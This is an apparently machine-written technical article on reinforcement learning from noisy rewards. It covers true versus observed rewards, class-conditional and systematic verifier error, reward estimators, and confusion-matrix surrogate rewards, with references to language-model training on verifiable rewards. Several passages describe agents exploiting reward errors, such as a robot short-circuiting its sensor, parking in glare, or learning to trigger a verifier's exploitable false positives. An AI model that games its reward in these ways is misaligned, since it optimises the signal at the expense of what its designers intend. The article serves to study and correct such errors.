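# Reinforcement learning from noisy rewards by estimating the noise

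## True rewards, observed rewards and kinds of reward error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical score, the reward, instead of from worked examples. The agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Standard algorithms maximise whatever reward they receive, but that reward may be wrong because, for example, a sensor misreads or a test suite misses a bug. One family of methods treats the observed reward as a randomly distorted copy of the true reward, which is the one the designer intended. These methods estimate the distortion and train the agent on a corrected reward. Whether this works depends mostly on the kind of error, and above all on whether the agent's own behaviour can cause it.

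### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high discounted return, which is the sum

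r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards what has just happened:

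Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves. The bracket contains both the current reward and Q(s′, b), which the algorithm learnt from earlier rewards, so an error in one state also affects the values of the states that lead to it. Small errors can add up to large ones. If the reward is too high by 0.2 at every step of a task that never ends, and γ is 0.99, the estimated return is too high by 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20.

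Policy-gradient methods do without the table and adjust the parameters of the policy itself, usually a neural network. In their simplest form, REINFORCE, they follow the gradient

∇ E[R] = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

in which R is the return of a whole run and the sum goes over its steps. The actions of a run become more probable in proportion to the return that the run earned. Language model training fits the same scheme: the prompt is the starting state, every word fragment the model writes is an action, and the reward comes once, when the answer is complete. The program or second model that checks the answer and issues the reward is a verifier.

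### The reward the designer means and the reward the agent gets

The reward in both formulas could be the true reward or the observed reward. The true reward r is the one the designer intends, and the agent does not see it. The observed reward r̃ is the one the agent receives and learns from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward jumps to its maximum while the true reward stays small.

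The gap between true and observed rewards can be milder when a human teacher gives the rewards. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who trains a robot and at some steps does not get round to giving a reward, so good behaviour sometimes goes unrewarded. With a unit test (a small program that runs code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs), the true reward is whether the code works and the observed reward is whether it passes. The two can differ considerably. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, cite a study of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, in which expanding the tests 80-fold lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

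### Three kinds of error

A hypothetical cleaning robot can mop a dirty tile, drive past it, or park in a patch of sunlight. Mopping has true reward 1, and the other two actions have true reward 0. The observed reward comes from a dirt sensor.

Zero-mean noise is random error that averages to zero, whatever the true reward. Suppose the sensor adds normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to the true reward. A single reading for driving past can then be higher than one for mopping. The average readings are still 1, 0 and 0, so the robot ends with the right policy, though it needs more trials than it would with a perfect sensor.

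Class-conditional noise is error whose probability depends on the true reward level and on nothing else. Let the sensor now report only "clean" or "dirty", 1 or 0. Two numbers describe how often it goes wrong. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of cases with low true reward in which the observed reward is high. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of cases with high true reward in which the observed reward is low. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3, mopping earns 0.7 on average and each of the other actions earns 0.2. Both averages are wrong, which is what it means to call the noise biased, and further trials will not move them to 1 and 0. For rewards of 0 and 1 the general relation is

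E[r̃ | r] = FPR + J · r, with J = 1 − FPR − FNR

as one can check by setting r to 0, which gives FPR, and then to 1, which gives 1 − FNR. J is the distance between the two averages, here 0.5, and so the factor by which the noise shrinks the signal. Statisticians know it as Youden's index, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trace the name to a paper of 1950. At J = 1 the verdicts are perfect. At J = 0 a bad action is as likely to earn a reward as a good one and there is nothing to learn from. Below zero, bad actions earn more than good ones.

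The same information fits in a table, the confusion matrix C, with one row for each true level and one column for each observed level. For the robot's sensor it is:

| | observed 0 | observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| true 0 | 1 − FPR = 0.8 | FPR = 0.2 |
| true 1 | FNR = 0.3 | 1 − FNR = 0.7 |

The determinant of this matrix is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is J again. The determinant equals J for any two rates. The matrix is larger when there are more than two reward levels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) uses three rows for Atari games with rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing level k when the true level is j.

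When J is positive, mopping still has the higher expected observed reward, and the bias matters little if a single answer gets a single verdict. Language model training commonly compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this comparison removes the constant FPR and leaves only the scaling by J. In a task with many steps, however, the constant can change the best policy. Suppose that mopping ends the robot's job. Under the true reward, discounting makes it best to mop at once. Under the observed reward, dawdling for one step and then mopping gives 0.2 now and a slightly discounted 0.7 on the next step, which is better than 0.7 now. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the robot never mops, even though J is 0.5. This is the practical reason to compute a corrected reward instead of accepting a weaker signal.

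Class-conditional noise is a strong assumption. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, divide it into two parts. The first is that the error rates do not vary with the prompt or the answer. The second is that, given whether the answer is correct, the verifier's error is independent of how the policy sampled the answer. They say real verifiers can violate the first part and, to some extent, the second. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, relax the first part slightly by letting the rates differ between prompts, but not between equally correct answers to the same prompt.

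Systematic error depends on some property of the state or the output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword. Unlike other kinds of error, systematic error is something the agent can learn to trigger or avoid. Suppose glare makes the robot's sensor read every sunlit tile as clean, and the sensor otherwise misses one mopped tile in ten. Mopping then earns 0.9 on average, driving past earns 0 and parking in the sun earns 1.

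| | true reward | average observed reward, zero-mean noise | average observed reward, class-conditional noise | average observed reward, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the tile | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Drive past | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Park in the sun | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The glaring sensor's error rates look harmless at first but change as the robot learns. If the untrained robot drives past and parks equally often, the FPR is 0.5, the FNR is 0.1 and J is 0.4. Once it has learnt to park and stopped driving past, the FPR is 1 and J is −0.1, even though the sensor hasn't changed. In Egashira and colleagues' definitions, the FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training under random noise, but can change as the model learns under systematic error.

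Some systematic errors don't reward bad behaviour. If a sensor never recognises a clean black tile, its false negatives are systematic, but the robot merely gets no reward for cleaning black tiles. The sunlit patch is what Gupta and Joshi call an exploitable false positive, an error that rewards bad behaviour which the agent can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Fresh errors and fixed errors

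It also matters whether the error is drawn anew on each visit to a state or is the same every time. Fresh errors average out. If the robot takes N independent readings of the same tile, the variance of their mean is 1/N of the variance of one reading. Romoff and colleagues build their method on this result. If one reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of twenty-five has a standard deviation of 0.1. With fresh class-conditional noise the mean also converges, but to 0.7 where the true reward is 1 and to 0.2 where it is 0. Someone who knows the FPR and FNR can calculate the true reward from that mean.

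Averaging repeated observations does not remove a fixed error. In the formal model of Everitt and colleagues, the observed reward is a deterministic function of the state and its true reward. The sunlit tile reads clean on every visit, so the mean of a thousand readings is exactly 1, and to the robot this looks like the most dependable reward in the house. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat reward corruption as a harder problem than ordinary reward noise, which most reinforcement learning methods allow for.

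A fixed error is not always one the agent can influence. Suppose a random tenth of the questions in a set of maths problems have wrong answer keys. The model cannot affect which questions these are, but each wrong key stays wrong every time its question comes up, so further attempts at that question will not expose the error. Only training on the other nine tenths, which teach the same mathematics, counteracts it. Real data sets have this defect. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval.

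Many verifiers are deterministic programs, so they make the same mistakes every time. A checker that compares strings and expects "1/2" will always reject "0.5". Its FNR is the proportion of correct answers it rejects among those a particular model writes, and it holds only while the model keeps writing the same mix of answers. Treating the checker's errors as random noise is therefore an approximation, but it can still be useful when the errors are spread over many kinds of answer and the model doesn't favor the kinds that the checker misjudges.

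### Where the approach came from

The idea of correcting for noise with known error rates comes from classification, where a program learns to sort examples from labels, some of which are wrong. In 1988 Angluin and Laird proposed a simple model in which every label flips with the same probability, below one half. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the probability depend on the class. They showed that anyone who knows the rates for the two classes can rewrite the loss, the penalty that a learning program minimises, so that its average over the noisy labels equals the loss under the clean ones. On synthetic data their methods classified more than 88% of examples correctly with 40% of the labels corrupted.

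In 2018, Romoff and colleagues took a different approach to noisy rewards. They trained a reward estimator to predict the average observed reward in a state, and the agent learned from this prediction instead of the single noisy sample. Wang and colleagues released a preprint the same year, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. They objected that such averaging suits noise with mean zero, while real reward noise is often biased. They adapted the construction of Natarajan and colleagues to rewards by estimating the confusion matrix, then replacing each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true one.

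Interest in noisy rewards revived in 2025 and 2026 with work on language models. Developers had begun to train these models on rewards from automatic verifiers, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They widely assumed that such rewards were hard to game. In October 2025, Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. both adapted label-noise corrections to this setting, and Cai et al. cited Wang and Natarajan as forerunners. By September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found 58 studies of verifier errors, their causes or their remedies.

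These papers use mostly the same algebra but share few symbols. The plus sign is the most confusing. Natarajan and Wang use it to mark cases whose true class is positive, so e₊ is a false negative rate. El Mansouri, and Gupta and Joshi, use it to mark a positive verdict, so ρ⁺ is a false positive rate. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on exploration in language models, uses α and γ, which usually denote the learning rate and the discount factor.

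| | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | ρ₋₁ | ρ₊₁ |
| Wang and colleagues | e₋ | e₊ |
| Cai and colleagues | ρ₀ | ρ₁ |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ |
| Gupta and Joshi | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ |
| Rad and colleagues | δ with index FP | δ with index FN |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | γ | α |

From here on, FPR and FNR mean these rates, whichever paper is under discussion. J always means 1 − FPR − FNR, not the training objective, which many reinforcement learning authors also call J.

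## Learning a reward estimator to average out zero-mean noise

Zero-mean noise affects how many trials an agent needs, but not the policy it finally learns. Romoff and colleagues aim to reduce the number of trials with their reward estimator.

### What the noise costs

Suppose each observed reward is the true reward plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the task never ends, and γ is 0.99. The noise in the return is ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …, where εₜ is the noise at step t. Variances of independent terms add, each multiplied by its squared weight, so the noise variance of the return is

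1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

That is a standard deviation of about 7. If two actions differ by 1 in true return, the agent needs about 400 runs of each to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to 0.5. In a deterministic environment without noise, one run of each would be enough.

The same holds for policy gradients. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that independent zero-mean noise of variance σ² leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average. For K runs of H steps, it adds at most

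σ² H W² / ( K (1 − γ)² )

to the variance, where W² is the expected value of the largest squared gradient of log π in a run. More runs shrink this term, but each one costs time.

An agent can avoid waiting for whole returns by learning V(s), the return it expects from state s. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves V(s) towards the target r̃ + γV(s′) after every step. This target directly contains the noise of only one reward, but V(s′) carries noise from earlier rewards. If V(s′) were exact and the learning rate α were fixed, the noise variance in V(s) would settle at α / (2 − α) times that of a single reward, which is a third at α = 0.5 and about a twentieth at α = 0.1. Lowering α therefore reduces the noise but slows learning.

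### Putting a prediction in place of the reward

Romoff and colleagues add their estimator to actor-critic algorithms. In these, one network, the actor, holds the policy and another, the critic, learns V. The reward estimator R̂ is a third network, and each has its own loss:

- The estimator minimises (r̃ − R̂)², the squared gap between its prediction and the observed reward.
- The critic minimises (R̂ + γV(s′) − V(s))², which is the usual TD loss with R̂ where r̃ would stand.
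- The actor minimises −log π(a | s) · (R̂ + γV(s′) − V(s)), so an action that turned out better than the critic expected becomes more probable.

Only the estimator uses the noisy reward directly. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged except that it uses the estimate instead, and this substitution works in any method that learns from sampled rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, uses the estimate to compute TD errors, then takes a weighted sum of those errors over many steps.

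The critic already learns an average, but that average, V, depends on the policy, so old evidence about it becomes outdated as the policy improves. A reward estimator can keep using rewards from early in training because the expected reward for a given state, action and next state stays the same.

R̂(s, a, s′) averages only over the noise, while R̂(s) also averages over the actions the policy takes, and so gives every action in a state the same reward. This matters in the Reacher task, which penalizes a simulated arm for large motor forces. Without any noise, Romoff and colleagues' agent scored −7.1 there with R̂(s, a, s′) and −99.9 with R̂(s), compared with −43.1 for a random policy.

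### The variance argument and its conditions

For the case where a table can hold every state, Romoff and colleagues compare the variance of the TD target with and without the estimator. With the sampled reward it is

var[r̃] + var[γV(s′)] + 2 cov[r̃, γV(s′)]

Now let R̂ be the mean of N independent rewards from the same state, action and next state. The reward's variance falls to var[r̃] / N, and the covariance falls by the same factor. Collecting terms, the target's variance changes by

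−(1 − 1/N) · ( var[r̃] + 2 cov[r̃, γV(s′)] )

The estimator therefore helps, for any N above 1, when the second bracket is positive, which it is whenever the covariance is zero or positive. The covariance is zero if the reward depends only on the state and action, and Romoff and colleagues expect it to be positive in most other cases. The bracket could be negative if high rewards tended strongly to lead to bad states, as when a robot gets more reward by running down its battery.

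They say that the argument carries over to returns of several steps. That also requires the estimates along a run to have independent errors, which fails if the run returns to the same state. Fresh noise in sampled rewards partly cancels over a run, but a stored estimate has the same error at every visit. For example, if an agent stays in one state forever, with γ = 0.99 and noise variance 1, its return has noise variance of about 50 with sampled rewards. With an estimate averaged from N rewards, the same error is added at every step, so the variance is 1 / (N (1 − γ)²), or 10,000 / N. The estimator gives lower variance only when N exceeds 199.

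### The original experiments

Romoff and colleagues first tested their estimator on a chain of five states that the agent crosses from left to right. Each state gives a reward of 1, 2 or 5 with probability one half and otherwise gives none. Over 100 episodes of TD learning, using the estimator's rewards gave more accurate state values than using the sampled rewards, even at high learning rates.

They then trained PPO for a million steps on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher), with 10 random seeds per setting. On six Atari games they used A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, for 10 million steps with 3 seeds. They compared their method with the plain algorithm and with a version that also trained its network to predict rewards but still learned from the sampled ones. The second baseline separates the effect of replacing the reward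 from the effect of learning to predict it.

The rewards were corrupted in three ways. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error with mean 0. Uniform noise replaces the reward, with some probability, with a random number between −1 and 1, and sparsity replaces it with 0 instead. The gain is the estimator's score minus the better baseline's score, divided by the difference between that baseline's score and a random policy's.

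| Setting | Noise levels | Average gain at each level |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, no noise | none | −8% |
| MuJoCo, Gaussian (standard deviation) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 29%, 74%, 90%, 176% |
| MuJoCo, uniform (probability) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 84%, 98%, 184%, 557% |
| MuJoCo, sparsity (probability) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 0%, −5%, 4%, 59%, 105% |
| Atari, no noise | none | −9% |
| Atari, Gaussian (standard deviation) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 13%, 263%, 685%, 633% |
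| Atari, uniform (probability) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 21%, 108%, 286% |
| Atari, sparsity (probability) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 | 10%, 21%, 43% |

The largest percentages are misleading because the divisor is tiny when the baseline is about as bad as a random policy. On HalfCheetah under the heaviest uniform noise, the gain is 2,044%, based on scores of 368 for the estimator, −305 for the better baseline and −272 for a random policy. Excluding that task lowers the average gain from 557% to 62%. On Pong under the heaviest Gaussian noise, a 32% gain is a score of −20.34 against −20.43, and both agents lose almost every point.

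Other gains are large. In Breakout, the better baseline scored 275 without noise and 11 under the heaviest Gaussian noise, where the estimator scored 210.

Without noise, the estimator lowered scores by 2% to 13% on the four robots. It also did worse in Seaquest under light Gaussian noise, and on Reacher and HalfCheetah at most levels of sparsity. Romoff and colleagues suspect that a network trained mostly on zeros learns the rare real rewards badly.

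They also checked the variance directly, by training a new critic on a fixed policy. The estimator cut the variance of the TD target by 60% on average under Gaussian noise, 77% under uniform noise and 63% under sparsity. Under the lightest Gaussian noise, its predictions were further from the true reward than the noisy rewards were on three of the four robots, yet the agent did better with the predictions on all four. Errors that are similar for neighbouring actions probably do less harm than independent ones, because they don't affect the comparison between those actions.

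### A larger retest

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, ran the estimator again on the same four robots, for two million steps and with 20 to 50 seeds, and got much less favourable results. Averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1 to 2, PPO scored 2,699 on Hopper and the estimator scored 2,709. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 2,736 and the estimator 2,872, a gap smaller than the standard errors of about 200 on the individual results. On Reacher, the estimator was clearly worse, scoring −17.0 against PPO's −10.1.

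The two studies differ mainly in their baselines. On HalfCheetah, Romoff and colleagues' plain PPO fell from 1,392 to −131 at a noise standard deviation of 0.4, while Chen and colleagues' PPO still reached 2,453 at a standard deviation of 2. The two groups used different code, and Chen and colleagues collected about twice as many steps per update, which averages out some noise even without an estimator. These differences may not explain the whole gap, but the estimator seems to help most when an algorithm handles noise badly without it.

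Chen and colleagues also tested noise that randomly moves a share of the rewards into other reward intervals, and concluded that the estimator matched PPO on average. But in their detailed scores, the estimator beat PPO in all twelve settings on Walker2d, ten on HalfCheetah, two on Hopper and none on Reacher. The researchers suggest that the drawbacks of learning the reward function sometimes outweigh the benefit of lower variance.

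### Errors of the estimator itself

That drawback is greatest early in training. An untrained network predicts arbitrary rewards, and the critic and actor learn from them as if they were real. Romoff and colleagues found that their algorithm occasionally diverged completely for this reason. To prevent this, they started with a mixture of the predicted and observed rewards and phased out the observed part over roughly the first fifth of training.

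Rarely visited states pose the same problem later in training. In a table, an estimate from a single visit is just that visit's noisy reward, so no noise is averaged out. A network instead generalises from common states, which can be worse. If an agent receives a reward of 1 once among thousands of zeros, the network's prediction for that state may barely change, whereas the observed reward would have entered the update in full. The agent may then be slow to repeat the behaviour that earned the reward.

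In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that a reward model's mean squared error on held-out data fell roughly as 1/N with the number of samples N, so ten times as many samples cut it about ninefold. This average barely reflects errors in rare states, which also affect the return if the policy starts to visit them. Timor and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an error of e in the predicted reward shifts the return by e / (1 − γ), or 100e at γ = 0.99.

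### Why averaging keeps the bias

More data reduces these errors, but it does not make the estimator converge to the true reward. For a fixed state, action and next state, the expected squared error of a prediction f is

E[(r̃ − f)²] = var[r̃] + (E[r̃] − f)²

The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero when f equals the mean observed reward. If the observed reward is r̃ = r + b + ε, where b is the bias and ε is noise with mean zero, the best prediction is r + b, so the estimator removes ε but keeps all of b.

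For the cleaning robot, the predictions therefore converge to the same wrong averages as repeated sensor readings. Timor and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policy gradients. The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is its variance plus ‖∇B‖², where B is the expected discounted sum of the biases along a run. The variance shrinks as 1/K, but more runs do not reduce ‖∇B‖².

Only the gradient of B matters, so some biases are harmless. With two-level noise that depends only on the true reward, the relation E[r̃ | r] = FPR + J · r gives

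∇(observed return) = J · ∇(true return) + FPR · ∇L

where L is the expected discounted number of steps in a run. If the agent cannot change the length of a run, the last term vanishes and the gradient merely shrinks by J. If it can, the agent also earns reward for prolonging or shortening its runs.

This qualifies a condition given by Chen and colleagues, who hold that reward estimation suits noise that leaves the best policy unchanged. Their example is noise that makes the mean observed reward equal ω₀r + ω₁, with ω₀ above zero. The mopping robot's rewards fit that formula, with ω₀ = 0.5 and ω₁ = 0.2, yet its best policy changes from mopping to dawdling. The formula guarantees that the best policy stays the same only if ω₁ is zero or the length of a run is fixed. Sparsity and uniform noise centred on 0 both have ω₁ = 0, since they only shrink the mean reward, so they were fair tests of the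 method even though neither has mean zero.

Wang and colleagues tested averaging without bias correction in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and found that it generally failed to find the best policy. Their surrogate rewards remove the bias but increase variance, so they suggest combining them with averaging.

### Earlier and later uses

Work on unbiased reward noise predates deep learning. Wang and colleagues cite Pendrith and Ryan's study of estimator variance (1997), Strens's Bayesian framework (2000) and case studies in small grid worlds by Moreno and colleagues (2006), which all assume unbiased noise. Learned reward models are older still, but they were usually used for planning. Sutton's Dyna (1990), for example, trained its policy partly on transitions from a learned model. Romoff and colleagues keep the real transitions and replace only the reward with a learned estimate.

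The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) presents the idea for a single decision. Subtracting the expected reward for an input lowers the variance of the policy gradient, but noise in the reward still adds variance. Training a predictor on samples to estimate the reward for that input and the chosen output lowers this added variance too.

*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) averages over a different source of randomness in language model training, the model's choice of answers. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's mean. With 8 answers and a true success rate of 0.5, that mean has a standard deviation of 0.18. If all 8 answers get the same reward, the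 model learns nothing from that prompt.

Kim and colleagues keep counts of successes and failures from earlier passes through the training data, multiplying them by a discount λ between 0 and 1 on each new pass. They estimate the success rate as the share of successes in the discounted total. Once the counts have built up, λ = 0.5 gives earlier passes half of the weight, which cuts the variance contributed by the current group to a quarter. But the success rate changes as the model learns, and the estimate lags behind it. If the rate rises from a steady 0.4 to 0.6, the estimate averages 0.5.

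In the paper's tests, the reward estimator raised accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over plain GRPO by 3.4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.3 points for one with 8 billion. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the gains were 10.1 and 8.3 points, respectively. The estimate is still an average of the verifier's verdicts, so if the verifier accepts wrong answers, the estimate converges to the rate at which answers pass, not the rate at which they are correct.

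## Computing an unbiased reward from a known confusion matrix

Averaging does not remove the bias in a reward, but anyone who knows the error rates can calculate a correction. Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward level with a fixed surrogate reward, and the agent learns from these surrogates with an ordinary algorithm. Their theorems assume the confusion matrix is known.

### Two reward levels

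Let the true reward be either r₋ or r₊, the lower and the higher level, and let r̂₋ and r̂₊ be the surrogates that the agent receives on observing each of them. Their average over the noise equals the true reward at both levels if

(1 − FNR) r̂₊ + FNR r̂₋ = r₊

FPR r̂₊ + (1 − FPR) r̂₋ = r₋

These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

r̂₊ = [ (1 − FPR) r₊ − FNR r₋ ] / J

r̂₋ = [ (1 − FNR) r₋ − FPR r₊ ] / J

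The cleaning robot's sensor had an FPR of 0.2, an FNR of 0.3 and a J of 0.5. Its surrogate rewards are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for "clean" and −0.2 / 0.5 = −0.4 for "dirty". Mopping now earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and each of the other actions earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 on average. The robot no longer has a reason to dawdle, because dawdling earns nothing on average and delays the reward for mopping.

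The agent receives either 1.6 or −0.4 for a mopped tile. Both values lie outside the range of the true rewards, but on average the agent receives the true reward of 1. The method therefore depends on the agent averaging over many rewards, as Q-learning does through its learning rate and policy gradients do through their batches.

Both surrogates come from one expression. Solving for the straight line through the two mean observed rewards gives E[r̃ | r] = b + J · r, with b = FPR · r₊ + FNR · r₋, and undoing it gives

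r̂ = (r̃ − b) / J

For rewards of 0 and 1, b is simply the FPR, and Cai and colleagues use the formula in that form to correct verifiers.

The derivation only needs J to be nonzero, so it also works when J is negative. With an FPR of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.9, J is −0.7, and the surrogates are −0.29 for an observed 1 and 1.14 for an observed 0. Without the correction the agent would get steadily worse, as Rad and colleagues saw when they trained a small language model to write Python with J below zero. But anyone applying the formula has to know the sign of J, since getting it wrong trains the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Cai and colleagues exclude negative J by assuming that FPR and FNR add up to less than 1.

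### Any number of levels

With M reward levels R₀, R₁ and so on, each true level gives one equation. If c_jk is the entry of C in row j and column k, the surrogates R̂₀, R̂₁, … must satisfy

c_j0 R̂₀ + c_j1 R̂₁ + … = R_j for every j

Stacked on top of each other, these equations read C R̂ = R, where R is the column of true levels and R̂ the column of surrogates. (Romoff and colleagues use the same symbol for their estimator, which is a different thing.) If C is invertible, the solution is

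R̂ = C⁻¹ R

and the proof that it is unbiased takes one line:

E[r̂ | r = R_j] = Σ c_jk R̂_k = (C C⁻¹ R)_j = R_j

The result also holds if the true reward for a state and action is random, because one can average over its levels as well. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applies the same inversion to a classifier's loss. The corrected loss can be negative, as the robot's surrogate reward was.

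C is not invertible if, for example, two true levels produce the same mix of observed levels. Any choice of surrogates then gives both levels the same average reward. However, an unbiased reward does not strictly require C to be invertible. Suppose that a sensor reports true rewards of 0 and 2 correctly and reports a true reward of 1 as 0 or 2 with equal probability. The determinant of C is zero, but the average observed reward already equals the true reward at every level.

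For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each one as a level. In Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, the rewards run from about −16 to 0, and they use 17 intervals. Finer intervals reduce the rounding error, but a matrix with 17 levels already has 272 independent entries to know or estimate. Chen and colleagues also object that the formula ignores the state and action, although similar states and actions often have similar rewards.

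### CartPole with 70% of rewards flipped

In CartPole the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It earns +1 at every step, and an episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. Wang and colleagues add noise by turning some of these rewards into −1. The task has no true reward of −1, so they set the FPR to 0.

If a reward of 1 flips to −1 with probability 0.7, the mean observed reward is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so the agent loses less by ending the episode early. With γ at 0.99, balancing the pole for the full 200 steps has an expected observed return of −34.6, while dropping it after 10 steps has one of −3.8. Under the true reward, the returns are 86.6 and 9.6. The agents do learn to drop the pole. At this noise level, one deep Q-learning agent trained on the observed rewards ended with an average score of 11.8 out of 200.

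J is 1 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the surrogates are

r̂₊ = (1 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) / 0.3 = 5.67

r̂₋ = (0.3 × (−1) − 0) / 0.3 = −1

Their average is 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 1 = 1, the true reward. Their variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.67² = 9.3, compared with 0.84 for the observed reward and 0 for the true one. Runs of three or four −1s are common, and a single 5.67 outweighs them.

CartPole is a forgiving test of the method because every true reward is the same. Replacing each reward with 1 would also be unbiased, and would have no variance. Whenever the mean reward is positive, the best policy is to keep the pole up, however far the mean is from 1. If the formula used a wrong flip rate, the mean would still be positive for any assumed rate above 0.4. A high CartPole score shows that a correction got the sign of the mean reward right, but is weak evidence that the correction is accurate. *DERAIL* (2020), a set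 of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards, isolates this problem in two three-state tasks. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in preference for long or short episodes does well on one of them for the wrong reason.

### Convergence and the cost in samples

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning on surrogate rewards converges, with probability 1, to the Q-values of the best policy under the true reward. They assume a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a known, invertible C. The learning rates must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth update of an entry meets both conditions, but a fixed rate meets only the first. The conditions apply to each entry of the Q-table, so the agent must keep trying every action in every state.

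The proof tracks the gap between each entry and its correct value. On average, the surrogate reward in the update cancels the true reward in the correct value, leaving at most γ times the largest gap in the table. The gaps therefore shrink, and the decreasing learning rates average out the noise if its variance is finite. The theorem applies only to a table of values, whereas Wang and colleagues use neural networks in most of their experiments.

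With two levels, the variance of the surrogate at a given true level is

e (1 − e) (r₊ − r₋)² / J²

where e is the error rate at that level. The table below gives the values for rewards of 0 and 1 when the FPR and FNR are equal. The last column is the number of surrogate rewards whose mean has a standard error of 0.1.

| FPR and FNR | J | Surrogate for observed 1 | Surrogate for observed 0 | Variance | 1/J² | Rewards needed |
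|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 6.25 | 131 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 25 | 600 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 | 100 | 2,475 |

For any number of levels, Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of the unbiased reward is at least that of the true reward and at most M² R²max / det(C)², where Rmax is the largest possible reward and the smallest is 0. With two levels, the upper limit is 4 R²max / J², which grows without bound as J approaches zero. This limit is loose. At error rates of 30%, it is 25, while the actual variance is 1.31.

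Their theorem on sample cost concerns phased Q-learning. In each of T phases, this algorithm draws m samples of the reward and next state for every state and action, from a simulator that can start anywhere, so the theorem leaves out the problem of exploration. To come within ε of the best possible value in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, a number of samples of the order of

|S| |A| T / ( ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)² ) · log( |S| |A| T / δ )

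is enough, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Without noise det(C) is 1, so noise multiplies the bound by 1/det(C)². That factor is 6.25 when both error rates are 30%.

The factor is an upper bound on how many more samples the agent needs, and the actual increase can be far smaller. The agent has to estimate both the average reward and the average value of the next state, and the proof sets m by whichever estimate needs more samples. The formula for m therefore uses the smaller of (1 − γ)² and det(C)²/M². With γ = 0.99 and two reward levels, (1 − γ)² is smaller unless J is below 0.02. In tasks with random transitions and long horizons, moderate reward noise may add little to the already large number of samples needed.

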